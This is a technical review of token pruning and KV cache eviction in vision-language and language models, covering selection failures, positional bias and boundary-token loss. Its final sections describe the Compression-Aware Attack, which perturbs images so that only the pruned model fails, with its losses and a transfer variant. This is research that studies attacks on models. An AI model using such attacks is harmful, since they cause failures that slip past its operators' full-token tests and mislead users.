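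The damage from reversing the selection also depends on how many tokens remain and on the layer where pruning happens. In Song and colleagues' test, deleting only the 128 most attended tokens did little damage. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* reports that beyond roughly the 20th layer, existing training-free methods do no better than random pruning. It attributes this to image tokens gradually losing their information as they pass through the model, which it tests by removing tokens and measuring the change in output probabilities. Scrambling the ranking at that depth should therefore make hardly any difference.

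### Exchanging tokens after a failure

Li and colleagues studied compression-specific failures, in which the model answers correctly about an altered image when it uses all its tokens but wrongly after compression. They asked whether keeping different tokens would have produced the correct answer.

Their test used LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip on POPE, TextVQA and MME, at budgets of 32, 64, 128 and 192 tokens. They chose questions the model answered correctly on the clean image, both without compression and at all four budgets. They then altered the images with VEAttack, an existing attack that disrupts the image encoder's output without using the question. It could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 and ran for at most 100 steps. They checked the answers every ten steps and kept the first version of each image that produced a compression-specific failure. After that, they held the image and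 the encoder's output fixed.

VisionZip keeps 27, 54, 108 and 162 individual tokens at the four budgets and fills the rest of each budget with merged tokens. Li and colleagues swapped some of the individual tokens for an equal number of omitted ones, then repeated the merging and reran the language model. Swapping 7.5% of the individual tokens replaces 2, 4, 8 or 12 of them, depending on the budget.

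They made the guided exchanges with the help of the right answer. In the calculation, they multiplied each token's vector by a factor g, equal to 1, and worked out how a small change in g would affect the loss on the right answer:

a(i) = − ∂ loss(right answer) / ∂ g(i), at g(i) = 1

If a(i) is high, strengthening token i makes the right answer more likely. The guided swap replaces the kept tokens that have the lowest a(i) with the omitted tokens that have the highest. For comparison, the researchers swapped the same number of tokens at random, using 40 random sequences for each case.

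At an exchange size of 7.5%, guided exchanges corrected 42.0% of the failures and random exchanges corrected 17.4%. These are exact recovery rates, which count a case only if the answer is right at that size. Some answers become right after a small exchange and wrong again after a larger one, so Li and colleagues also report cumulative recovery, which counts a case if any exchange up to that size corrected it. The cumulative rates at 7.5% were 45.2% for guided exchanges and 21.1% for random ones. Guided exchanges led by 22.5 to 24.1 percentage points in cumulative recovery at every size from 5% to 15%.

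Both kinds of exchange used the same encoder output, budget and number of exchanged tokens, so the difference must come from which tokens the model kept. At the budget of 32, replacing two tokens corrected 38.6% of the failures.

However, the guided rate only shows how often a better set of tokens exists. Since the rule picks tokens that make the right answer more likely, some recovery is close to guaranteed, especially on POPE and MME, where a question has only two possible answers. It would have helped to also guide the exchange towards the wrong answer on questions that the pruned model gets right. If exchanging two well-chosen tokens could overturn those answers just as easily, the 42% would mainly reflect how sensitive the model is to any targeted exchange. An exchange guided by the clean image's ranking, as in Zhang and colleagues' control, would not have needed the correct answer and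 would better estimate what an improved pruning method could achieve.

On the other hand, 42% is probably too low as an estimate of how many failures some exchange could correct. The values a(i) rate each token separately, which assumes that the benefit of keeping a token doesn't depend on which others are deleted. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* tested this assumption at layer 7 by deleting the lowest-ranked 25%, 50% or 75% of the image tokens and calculating how much it would help to restore each deleted token. The tokens most worth restoring changed with the set of deleted tokens, even though the layer and the tokens' vectors stayed the same. Searching over combinations of tokens would presumably correct more failures than ranking them one by one.

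Exchanging 2 to 12 tokens at random corrected about one failure in six. This is probably because Li and colleagues took each image at the first check that showed a failure, when the answer had only just changed and a small disturbance could change it back. The same exchanges might correct fewer failures in images taken from later in an attack.

The experiment included only cases that had already failed, so it also can't show how common such failures are. In the paper's main comparison, VEAttack caused compression-specific failures on only about 5% of the questions that the model had answered correctly both with and without VisionZip, averaged over the three benchmarks and four budgets. It made the unpruned model fail on 38% to 61% of the questions that model had answered correctly, depending on the benchmark.

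### Restoring evidence and removing misleading tokens

A guided exchange both adds helpful tokens and removes unhelpful ones. Li and colleagues tested each change separately by making the other random, with the exchange still at 7.5%. The table gives exact recovery, averaged over benchmarks and budgets.

| | Random tokens out | Least helpful tokens out |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens in | 17.4% | 28.0% |
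| Most helpful tokens in | 33.4% | 42.0% |

On average, bringing in the most helpful tokens adds 15.0 points and removing the least helpful adds 9.6. Doing both adds slightly less than the sum of the two.

With a budget of 32 tokens, restoring evidence adds 18.6 points and removing tokens with a negative a(i) adds only 3.8, but with 192 tokens the gains are 12.6 and 15.9. A token with a negative a(i) makes the right answer less likely, so the removed tokens may have been misleading the model and not just taking up space. This suggests that losing a needed patch is not the only reason a pruned model fails. The unpruned model had the same misleading tokens and still answered correctly, presumably because the tokens that VisionZip left out had outweighed them.

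### Representation drift

An attack changes the tokens' vectors as well as their ranks, so a restored token may no longer contain what it did in the clean image. Li and colleagues measured this representation drift from the angle between a token's clean vector and its attacked one:

drift = (1 − cos(h_clean, h_attacked)) / 2

Drift is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Within each benchmark and budget, the researchers sorted the failures into thirds by the average drift of the restored tokens. Restoring evidence added 20.5 points in the third with the least drift (average 0.314), 14.0 in the middle third (0.395) and 10.3 in the third with the most drift (0.452). Across individual cases, the gain fell by about 8.1 points for each 0.1 increase in drift.

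A badly distorted token is plausibly less useful when it returns, but the pattern isn't uniform. At the budget of 64, the gain was 18.2 points for images with the least drift, 7.0 for those in the middle and 18.0 for those with the most. Li and colleagues rightly claim only an association, because images with more drift may differ in other ways, such as having needed more attack steps before the pruned model failed.

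Drift was also large in all three groups. A value of 0.314 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees, and 0.452 to about 84 degrees. Restoring tokens that were nearly perpendicular to their original direction still corrected some answers. Either the angle leaves out much of what the language model gets from a token, or these tokens helped for some reason other than the evidence they originally held. Li and colleagues nevertheless built the association into their attack, CIRA, which lowers the rank of important tokens while limiting their drift, so that the unpruned model can still use them.

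## Ordinary inputs on which the scores discard needed tokens

A token the model needs can also rank low in an unaltered image. These failures are the baseline for judging any attack, because a pruning method that already loses important tokens on clean images will look fragile under almost any disturbance. Text models have a similar problem when they evict entries from the KV cache, where a bad eviction can remove the model's instructions.

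### Tokens at the top of the image

The VisPruner paper noted that text tokens in LLaVA attend most to the image tokens nearest to them in the sequence. Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) measured how much this skews pruning in *Feather the Throttle*. They ran FastV on a model combining the SigLIP image encoder with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and removed 75% of the image tokens after layer 3. Across 12 benchmarks, the surviving tokens sat on average 80.7% of the way down the image. An unbiased selection would average about 50%, and keeping only the bottom quarter of every image would average 87.5%.

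Like the VisPruner paper, Endo and colleagues trace the bias to the model's rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The bias was weaker when they pruned after layer 8, 16 or 24. Video models have a related problem. Sun, Shen and colleagues report in *AdaTP* that attention scores are higher at both ends of the sequence of image tokens and at the same positions in frame after frame.

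The drop in performance depended heavily on the task. With 75% of the tokens removed, it was 4.8% on POPE, 7.7% on GQA and only 0.1% on VSR, a test of spatial relations. It was 42% on TextVQA and 86% to 91% on four localization datasets, where the model has to mark the object that a phrase describes.

A model could lose the top of most pictures and still do well on the other benchmarks because the top tokens pass their information to later tokens in the first three layers, before FastV removes them, or because the questions don't need the top of the picture. Endo and colleagues tested this by recording which tokens FastV kept and running the model again with only those tokens from the start. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that the questions don't need the top of the picture. Removing the whole image lowered the scores substantially on most benchmarks, so the questions do need some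 of the picture, but almost any part is enough. Zhang and colleagues' filter in the noise experiments doesn't solve this problem, because it removes only questions that need no image at all.

Endo and colleagues then tried other ways of choosing tokens. One left RoPE out of the score but kept it in the model. Another ignored attention and kept an evenly spaced grid of tokens. The table gives the average localization score and the TextVQA score for each.

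| Selection rule | Localization, layer 3 | TextVQA, layer 3 | Localization, layer 8 | TextVQA, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention score | 5.9 | 31.8 | 23.3 | 45.0 |
| Attention without RoPE | 16.7 | 41.6 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| Evenly spaced grid | 28.0 | 41.4 | 30.3 | 42.2 |
| Attention without RoPE, plus grid | 27.2 | 46.6 | 35.6 | 51.7 |

At layer 3, leaving RoPE out of the attention scores nearly tripled localization performance, but selecting tokens on a grid that ignores both the image and the question did much better still. Positional bias is therefore only part of the problem with attention at that depth. At layer 8, combining the two methods was clearly best, although the combination also kept somewhat more tokens than the other rules. The final method, FEATHER, uses this combination at layer 8 and prunes again at layer 16 using attention without RoPE. It kept only 3.3%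 of the image tokens for the second half of the model, and localization performance fell by 26% compared with the unpruned model.

Song and colleagues' method scores each image patch by its similarity to the question. Raw CLIP similarity is often higher for background patches than for the object in the question, so keeping the patches with the highest similarity would tend to discard the object. For models built on CLIP, they therefore had to reverse the sign of the similarity.

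Reading and localization scores also drop under methods that don't use text attention. *Disagree to Prune* (2026) compares four methods at a retention rate of 2.5%, which would leave about 14 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens. On DocVQA, a test on scanned documents, the full-token score of 93.4 fell to between 12.9 and 19.5. One of the localization scores fell from 94.6 to between 12.7 and 15.3. POPE fell less, from 90.8 to between 73.3 and 85.0. Despite its bias, FastV scored 41.2 on TextVQA, while VisionZip scored 15.4 and ToMe 24.9. With so few tokens, some guidance from the question apparently helps a good deal when the answer is a particular word in the picture.

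### Questions that survive almost any selection

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, tested how much the choice of tokens matters for each question. For every question that the unpruned model answered correctly, they pruned the image tokens at random ten times and counted how often the answer stayed correct. With 64 tokens, the model still answered more than 80% of these questions correctly in at least eight of the ten trials on MMBench-EN (a general multiple-choice test), POPE and MME. On TextVQA, it answered 48.5% of them correctly in three trials or fewer.

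A simple model shows why the difference is so large. Suppose an image has M patches, N of which each suffice to answer the question, and a method keeps B patches at random. The chance of keeping at least one sufficient patch is

p = 1 − C(M − N, B) / C(M, B)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 64 of 576 patches, p is 11% if only one patch suffices, 70% if ten do and 91% if twenty do. A dog that fills twenty patches will survive nearly any selection, provided that any one of those patches is enough to recognise it. A word that fits in one patch depends almost entirely on the score.

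Average accuracy hides losses in another way as well. If A is the unpruned model's accuracy, the pruned model's accuracy is

A − A × r(correct to wrong) + (1 − A) × r(wrong to correct)

where the two r terms are the shares of right and wrong answers that pruning reverses. For Qwen3-VL-8B with 20% of its tokens, Li, Chen and colleagues report losses of 8.85% and gains of 7.76%. Taken as shares of all questions, these leave a net fall of about 1.1 points, although pruning changed roughly one answer in six from right to wrong or back.

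Some of the gains are real but accidental, as in one example where pruning removed the part of a stop sign that had misled the full model. Others come from guessing. Li, Chen and colleagues took the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right in every random trial, and checked how many the model also got right with no image. The share rose from about 45% with 196 tokens to 76% with 16 tokens. Counting such answers as successes overstates how well a pruning method keeps visual evidence.

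Pruning can also make a correct answer less probable without changing the model's top choice. *DiFiT* (2026) took 7,141 cases that the full model and every pruned version answered correctly under greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token. When the models instead sampled each token according to its probability, the full model answered wrongly 1.31% of the time, and FastV with 20% of its tokens did so 2.40% of the time. An accuracy test with greedy decoding would have shown no difference on these cases. Correct answers also turned wrong more often where pruning had shifted the output probabilities more, so a small disturbance may overturn these answers more easily.

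Ordinary image corruption doesn't always cause much harm. *HAP* (2026) reports an overall degradation of around 3% for its pruning method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B across two tests, one with 49 kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and weather, and the other with multi-turn conversations. The paper presents this as evidence that the method's pruning decisions are stable, but Rossigneux and colleagues' experiment with added noise showed that accuracy can't establish that.

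### High attention and small contributions

Even without positional bias, attention would be an incomplete measure of importance because it omits the length of the value vector. A token with a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds 0.03 to the update, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 2 adds 0.10. A pruner that ranks by attention keeps the first token and drops the second. Later layers may also amplify the update or make no use of it.

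Attribution methods try to measure a token's effect on the final output. Yan, Hui and Xu, in *Attribution-Driven Adaptive Token Pruning for Transformers*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, use integrated gradients for this. Write x for the input vectors, x′ for a neutral baseline and F for the output being explained. The attribution of coordinate i is

(x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x

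Each token's importance score is the length of the vector computed for it. Yan and colleagues compared selecting tokens by attention with selecting them at random and with a residual-based rule that they treat as an upper bound. On SST-2 (film-review sentiment) and MRPC (recognising paraphrases), selecting by attention left considerable room for improvement.

Computing gradients for every input takes too much computation, so their method, AD-TP, trains a small predictor to imitate the attribution scores and another to choose how many tokens to keep. *Attribution-Driven Adaptive Token Pruning for Transformers* reports that this cut FLOPs on the language benchmark GLUE by an average factor of 7.8 and raised performance by 0.6%. It is hard to tell how much of that comes from better scores, because AD-TP also trains the model with guidance from a larger teacher and adapts the number of tokens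 kept to each input. The attribution is also rough, because Yan and colleagues by default approximate the average with a single gradient step, though more steps brought gains of less than 1%. The predictor's ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.75 with the attribution ranking, so the two can still select different tokens near the cut-off.

Taking a plain average of attention over heads is also unreliable, because it loses information that the separate heads carry. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) deleted parts of the input, measured how the model's output changed, and used the results to learn how to combine the attention of different heads. Their method performed about as well as attribution by many separate deletions, with much less computation.

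Scoring image tokens by their relevance to the text can discard needed ones for similar reasons. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) grouped image tokens by their role in the model and protected particular groups from pruning. Keeping tokens with little direct semantic content sometimes maintained or improved performance. Such tokens may still affect how the model processes the others.

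### How KV cache eviction works

Discarding tokens is harder while a text model is writing a reply, because the model must select which tokens to keep before it generates the words that may depend on them. There is still a strong reason to discard them, because the cache of their keys and values can take up a lot of memory. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model processing eight sequences of 128,000 tokens may need up to 330 gigabytes for its keys and values alone.

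Most eviction methods follow the same steps:

1. The model reads the input and stores a key and a value for every token in each layer.
2. The method takes the queries of some recent tokens (32 in these experiments) and scores each stored entry by the attention it receives from each query.
3. It combines the 32 scores for each entry into one, usually by averaging.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring entries and deletes the others.
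5. Each new token attends only to the entries that remain.

The procedure assumes that entries which have been important so far will stay important, which Feng and colleagues call the stability assumption. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B summarizing government reports, keeping half the cache. They measured an entry's importance as its attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector after the layer's output projection, which corrects for the problem with small value vectors. At every step of the summary, they calculated the surviving half's share of the full cache's total importance.

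When they chose the entries by the scores of a single past token, the half they kept held 0.92 of the importance on average, but the share fell as low as 0.34 and was below 0.5 at 89 steps. Many good steps raised the average, which does not help if the model needed a deleted figure at one of the bad steps. The model also builds on its own earlier words, so one wrong figure can affect the rest of the summary.

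### Worst-case aggregation

Averaging the scores of all 32 past tokens barely helped, as the results from the same trial show.

| Basis for keeping half the cache | Lowest share of importance retained | Steps below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from one past token | 0.34 | 89 |
| Average over 32 past tokens | 0.33 | 65 |
| Worst-case aggregation | 0.61 | 0 |

Averaging favours entries that are moderately useful to many queries over entries that are vital to one. Suppose entry A receives a score of 0.02 from each of the 32 queries, while entry B receives 0.32 from one query and 0 from the rest. Their averages are 0.02 and 0.01, so the method keeps A and deletes B. If B holds the date of a contract, the model may have needed it for one earlier sentence and may need it again for a later one.

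Feng and colleagues replace the average with the highest score, since the worst outcome of deleting an entry is losing it when it matters most. They then add a floor, because 32 queries may not include any that needed the entry. If I(j, i) is the score of entry i for query j, the new score is

R(i) = max( max over j of I(j, i), R̄ )

where R̄ is the average, over all the entries in a head, of each entry's highest score. In the full method, DefensiveKV, the scores at this stage are attention weights, and the method multiplies R(i) by the length of the projected value vector afterwards. Entries raised to the same floor therefore compete by their value vectors alone. Heads with generally higher peaks also get a higher floor, which protects more of their entries when the heads in a layer compete for space. A variant, Layer-DefensiveKV, lets entries compete across layers too.

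Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.2 with the full cache on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs. With 20% of the cache, it averaged 43.9 using CriticalKV, the best earlier method, 46.7 using DefensiveKV and 48.0 using the layered variant of DefensiveKV. The test was demanding because Feng and colleagues compressed each document before the model saw the question. On questions about a single document, CriticalKV kept 74.8% of the full-cache quality, DefensiveKV 89.6% and the layered variant 96.7%.

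The DefensiveKV paper also reports a test that hid one or four key sentences in a 32,000-token text and kept 10% of the cache. The combined score was 103 with averaging, 179 with the maximum alone and 194 with the floor added. CriticalKV scored 140 on the same test, although the paper describes it as differing from DefensiveKV only in how it aggregates token scores. Some of the improvement over 103 may therefore come from something other than the aggregation method.

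Ranking entries by their maximum past score instead of an average over 32 queries also raised the lowest share of importance retained on all six datasets compared, from 0.28–0.47 to 0.50–0.62. Half the importance can still be missing at the worst step, because an entry's past scores don't predict whether it will become relevant for the first time later. Using the maximum may also make deliberate manipulation easier, because a single unusual query can keep an entry in the cache, whereas it contributes only 1/32 of the average.

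### Losing the edges of the prompt

Some of the most harmful deletions remove tokens that carry no information about the subject. A chat model's input begins with a start marker and the system instruction, and it usually ends with the user's question and a marker that opens the model's turn. In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, Garcia (2026) tested what happens when eviction can remove these boundary tokens.

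The main experiment tested Qwen2.5-3B on 162 question-answering items from LongBench. The prompts averaged about 1,920 tokens, and the cache kept 256 of them, or 13%. Garcia scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With nothing evicted, the model scored only 0.315, partly because replies were limited to 128 tokens and longer prompts were truncated. The protected condition reserved 26 of the 256 places in the cache for the first tokens and 26 for the last.

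| Eviction rule | F1 without protection | F1 with protection |
|---|---|---|
| LRU (deletes the least recently used entry) | 0.011 | 0.282 |
| H2O (accumulated attention) | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| SnapKV (accumulated and current attention) | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| StreamingLLM-style (first four tokens and a recent window) | 0.027 | 0.184 |
| Random | 0.027 | 0.250 |

Under unprotected LRU, 96% of the items scored near zero. Garcia's counts imply that about 65 of the 162 items (40%) scored zero even with the full cache, but the model still did much worse with LRU. Without protection, it generated nearly the full 128 tokens, and 95.3% of its four-token sequences were repetitions, compared with 0.1% under protection.

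Protecting 26 tokens at each end of the prompt recovered 89.8% of the full-cache score, compared with 55.6% for protecting 52 at the start and 60.6% for protecting 52 at the end. In a pilot with 30 items, the first token received about 75% of the attention that went to the opening tokens, and the other boundary tokens received less than half of what an even spread would give them. This may explain why attention alone doesn't protect these tokens. H2O and SnapKV would tend to keep the first token and delete the instruction after it.

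Garcia concludes that protection matters far more than the choice of score. That is clearly true in this experiment, where random eviction with protection beat every unprotected rule by a wide margin. It is less certain that deployed systems would collapse in the same way. Garcia's audit of published eviction code found that four implementations keep a window of recent tokens, which should preserve the question. Feng and colleagues also saw no such collapse, with SnapKV keeping 82% of the full LongBench score at a 20% cache, but the question in their test arrived after eviction, so SnapKV could not have deleted it.

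The StreamingLLM-style rule's low score is also hard to explain. The rule keeps the first four tokens and a recent window long enough to contain the question, yet it scored 0.027. LRU with only the last 26 tokens protected scored 0.181. If losing the question and the first token were the main cause of the collapse, the StreamingLLM-style rule should have scored higher.

Protection also helped much less with longer inputs. It covers only the edges of the text, so it can't preserve the fact that answers the question when that fact lies deep in the middle. In a 64,000-token retrieval test on Qwen3-4B, LRU with a cache of 4,096 reached 39.8% of the full-cache score with protection and 34.7% without it. H2O reached only 7.8% even with protection.

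### Permanent deletion and selection for each query

An evicted entry cannot be recovered. If the model deletes a client's name after reading a contract and the user later asks for it, better scores at that point cannot restore it. FastV's deletions are permanent in the same sense.

Sparse attention can avoid discarding tokens permanently by keeping the whole cache and choosing from it again for each query. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, works this way. A small scoring module compares the current token with all the earlier ones, and the main attention calculation then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The scores can still be wrong, and a wrong word that the model has already written stays in the text, but a token left out for one query can still be selected for a later one.

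Selecting cache entries for each query reduces computation but uses more memory than eviction, which also shrinks the cache. Feng and colleagues could fit twice as many long sequences on one processor after evicting 80% of the cache. InfLLM, which Garcia describes among earlier methods, moves evicted entries to ordinary computer memory, from which the model can fetch them again.

A score that works for one query may be a poor basis for deleting entries permanently. QUEST scores entries by their relevance to the current query, which makes sense if the selection can change for the next query. When Garcia used that score to delete entries permanently, without protection, the model's F1 was 0.008, lower than with random eviction.

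### Shortening the prompt before the model reads it

Prompt compression removes words before the language model processes any of them. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) scores the words of a prompt with two attribution methods, GlobEnc and DecompX. GlobEnc measures how strongly each token influences the others in every layer of an encoder, accounting for vector lengths and the paths that bypass attention, then combines these influences across layers. This addresses some weaknesses of raw attention, but the scores must still predict which tokens a different model will need.

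Mistakes in prompt compression are even harder to repair than mistakes in cache eviction. A model that evicts a token from the cache has already read it, and the representations of later tokens may carry some of its meaning. With prompt compression, if the word "not" in "do not share the customer's address" ranks too low and is dropped, the model receives the opposite instruction and has no sign that anything is missing. Rewording the text around an instruction could also change its score, even if a person would read both versions the same way. Attackers can also make a model discard fewer tokens, as No-Skim does by changing words in a text model's input.

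Shortening a prompt can improve the answer when the scores fit the task. In a question-answering test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their learned combination of attention heads to remove the less important parts of the supporting text, and the answers improved.

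## Attacks that reorder tokens so that only the pruned model fails

Pruning methods sometimes drop needed tokens from ordinary images. An attacker can cause this deliberately by altering an image so that unimportant patches outrank important ones. Zhang and colleagues designed the Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) to do this without changing the unpruned model's answers.

Attacks that break only the pruned model matter in practice because a busy service may prune more heavily to save compute, while its developers may have tested the model with all its tokens. Those tests would miss an image that causes errors only under pruning, and engineers who reran it later on an idle system would see a correct answer. Ordinary attacks are poorly suited to studying this problem because they break the unpruned model too. Pruning can even disrupt attacks transferred from another model, according to *Visual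 Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026).

### How CAA chooses what to change

Let D measure how much two outputs differ. For an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise D(pruned output on x + δ, original output) − λ × D(full-token output on x + δ, original output), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term rewards errors under pruning and the second penalises errors without it. The number λ sets how much the second term counts.

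CAA optimises losses on the tokens at the first pruning layer rather than this expression directly, because the step that discards tokens gives almost no gradient. None of these losses includes the model's answer, so only the choice of which patches to alter protects the answer the model gives when it keeps all its tokens.

The attack is white-box and targets the first pruning layer. Later pruning layers don't matter much, since they can only keep tokens that survived the first one.

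CAA changes only the pixels in the patches whose tokens rank lowest in the clean image. The unpruned model still receives the important patches unaltered, so it usually has enough information for a correct output. The pruned model loses that information if it keeps the altered tokens instead of the important ones. CAA appears to alter about as many tokens as the model keeps, so at a retention rate of 20% it changes about a fifth of the image.

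To move these tokens up, Zhang and colleagues adapt Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a method from recommender systems that learns which of two items a user prefers. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the ranking loss is

−α Σ log σ(s(l) − s(h)) − β Σ log σ(s(l_b) − s(l_a))

The first sum covers every pair of a token l from L and a token h from H, and it shrinks as l overtakes h. The second sum covers pairs within L where l_b ranked below l_a in the clean image, and it reverses their order so that the least informative patches end up at the top. Without the second sum, the pruned model might keep the most useful of the low-ranked patches.

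A low-ranked patch can still contain a clue, such as the edge of the object in question. The attack therefore also pushes the vectors of the promoted tokens away from their clean values:

erasure loss = − mean over l in L of ‖v(l, attacked) − v(l, clean)‖²

The last term raises the query-key products used to compute the attention scores. CAA minimises a weighted sum of all three terms by projected gradient descent.

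### The three measures

Zhang and colleagues judge the attack by comparing accuracy M on clean and attacked images, with all tokens and with pruning:

- uncompressed performance retention = M(attacked, full) / M(clean, full)
- compressed attack effectiveness = 1 − M(attacked, pruned) / M(clean, pruned)
- compression sensitivity gap = retention + effectiveness − 1

The gap is large only if the unpruned model keeps most of its accuracy under attack and the pruned model loses most of its accuracy. Each model is compared with its own clean accuracy, so the gap excludes accuracy lost to pruning alone.

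For LLaVA on POPE, with FastV keeping 20% of the image tokens, the attack lowered full-token accuracy from 97.75% to 91.96% and pruned accuracy from 88.42% to 36.33%. Retention is 0.9408 and effectiveness is 0.5891, which gives

0.9408 + 0.5891 − 1 = 0.5299

or a gap of 53.0%. If the test had 311 questions, as the scores suggest, the unpruned model went from 304 correct answers to 286, and the pruned model from 275 to 113.

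An accuracy of 36% on yes-or-no questions is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the filter removed questions that were answered the same way without the image. With only two possible answers, a model that is right with the image on the remaining questions must be wrong without it. If the filter used LLaVA's own answers, LLaVA would score only about 2% on these questions without the image. An attack that only removes the visual evidence can therefore push accuracy far below 50%. Qwen2.5-VL fell to 6.1% in the same test, or 19 correct answers out of 311. The same attack would reduce accuracy less on the whole of POPE, where a model can often guess correctly.

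Across the 27 combinations of model, benchmark and pruning method, the unpruned models lost 8.0% of their accuracy on average, while the pruned models lost 56.6%. The gap averaged 47.61%, compared with 2.36% for random noise. By benchmark, the average gap was 56.3% on POPE, 46.9% on TextVQA and 39.6% on MME.

Some entries in the tables are inconsistent with the formula. For Qwen2.5-VL on POPE with SparseVLM, the paper reports a gap of 33.4%, but the accuracies in the same row give 46.3%. The reported value matches the row for PyramidDrop, so it is probably a copying error. Correcting it would raise the overall average to 48.1%. In a few other rows, the reported retention is wrong but the gap is right.

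Other entries are harder to correct. With PyramidDrop on POPE, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT have identical attacked accuracies to four decimal places, 0.9363 without pruning and 0.2038 with it, which is unlikely for two different models. LLaVA-NeXT's attacked scores on POPE also match fractions with a denominator of 157, while its clean scores match fractions with a denominator of 311. If the clean and attacked scores came from different sets of questions, that would explain how the model appears to retain 100.5% of its accuracy under attack with FastV. These problems make individual rows unreliable, but they don't change the main finding, because the smallest of the 27 gaps is still 30.4%.

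The size of the perturbation limits the attack more. The main tests allow pixel changes of up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. Low-ranked patches are often plain background, where a change of that size is easiest to see, but Zhang and colleagues call the result largely imperceptible because the attack alters only a small part of the image. They also tested limits of 16/255 and 64/255. The attack grew stronger as the limit rose, but at larger limits the full-token answers began to get worse and visible artefacts appeared.

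### Which parts of the attack matter

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of CAA with one part removed or replaced. The table gives the average gap for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL over the three benchmarks, with FastV at 20% retention.

| Version | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|
| Full CAA | 58.4% |
| No reversal within the low-ranked group | 49.5% |
| No erasure | 48.9% |
| No query-key term | 48.6% |
| Alters the whole image | 34.8% |
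| Alters only the top-ranked patches | 19.2% |
| Raises absolute scores, with no pairwise loss | 13.6% |

Altering the whole image mainly hurt the unpruned models, whose retained accuracy fell from 91.5% to 76.9%. This supports leaving important patches unaltered. Doing so doesn't fully protect the unpruned models, because the image encoder's attention mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, and because low-ranked patches can contain the answer. On TextVQA, LLaVA kept only 83.4% of its full-token accuracy under CAA. FastV's bias against the top of the picture may partly explain this.

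When the attack altered only the top-ranked patches, it had to destroy their content while keeping them highly ranked. The pruned Qwen2.5-VL still lost 74.3% of its accuracy on POPE and 56.5% on TextVQA, but the pruned LLaVA lost only 18.9% and 29.7%. The unpruned models depended on the same patches and lost between 12% and 31%, which limited the gap between the pruned and unpruned models.

The largest drop came from replacing the pairwise loss. Zhang and colleagues explain that raising a token's score doesn't get it into the retained set unless it overtakes a competitor. That is true of any top-k rule, but it is less clear that the pairwise form produced the improvement. Attention weights over 576 image tokens average less than 0.002, and for such small differences log σ(z) is almost a straight line:

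log σ(z) ≈ −log 2 + z / 2

The loss then pushes a pair already in the desired order nearly as hard as a pair in the wrong order. Unless the code rescales the scores, the loss does little more than raise the total score of the low-ranked group and lower that of the top group. The improvement may have come from lowering the competitors' scores, or from summing over thousands of pairs, which gives ranking more weight relative to the other losses.

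The effect of erasure depends on the task. Without it, LLaVA's gap fell only from 53.0% to 52.4% on POPE, but from 54.4% to 39.6% on TextVQA. On POPE, then, losing the original evidence was enough to cause nearly all the failures. CAA alters only patches that originally ranked low, so pruning an attacked image with the clean image's ranking should discard most of the altered patches and undo most of the harm, as it did with random noise.

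### Why the error becomes permanent

Zhang and colleagues tracked the token ranking through the model's layers using Top-100 preservation and Bottom-100 infiltration, the measures from their noise experiments. At layer 2, which the attack targeted, many of the 100 tokens ranked lowest for the clean image had moved into the top 100. When the model kept all its tokens, the later layers shifted attention back towards the tokens that had originally ranked high. They could not do this when FastV pruned at layer 2, because those tokens had been removed.

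This trace fits the accuracy results well, but it follows attention rather than information, so it doesn't establish that the later shift is why the full-token model answers correctly. The model may also have collected what it needed from the important patches in the first two layers, as Chen and colleagues' account of "anchor" tokens would suggest. If those layers had collected everything, though, pruning at layer 2 would have been harmless, so at least some of the evidence must still be in the image tokens at that point.

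Tighter pruning generally widens the gap. Here are the results for FastV at five retention rates.

| Tokens kept | LLaVA, POPE | Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | LLaVA, TextVQA | Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.6% | 44.8% | 27.0% | 41.3% |
| 40% | 33.4% | 57.7% | 29.1% | 45.8% |
| 30% | 42.5% | 66.9% | 31.3% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 53.0% | 84.1% | 54.4% | 65.2% |
| 10% | 77.1% | 81.6% | 63.7% | 58.4% |

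When the model keeps fewer tokens, the attacker needs to alter fewer patches. On POPE, LLaVA retained 92.1% of its full-token accuracy when the target kept half its tokens, and 98.7% when it kept a tenth. Heavy pruning therefore makes the attack more damaging and harder to notice in full-token tests. But even at 50% retention, where an ordinary user would see hardly any loss from pruning, LLaVA's POPE accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 60.5%.

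The attacker doesn't need to know the pruning settings exactly. If the model keeps more tokens than expected, some will be clean and weaken the attack, but altered tokens still dominate if it keeps fewer. When FastV pruned LLaVA at layer 2, an attack aimed at that layer produced a gap of 69.9% on POPE, and one aimed at layer 8 still produced a gap of 41.1%.

### Transferring the attack to an unknown model

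T-CAA, the transfer version of CAA, needs neither the target model's parameters nor its pruning settings, so it targets a range of layers instead of one. The experiments used layers 1 to 11. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this range would cover over 80% of the plausible configurations that keep between 10% and 40% of the image tokens on average.

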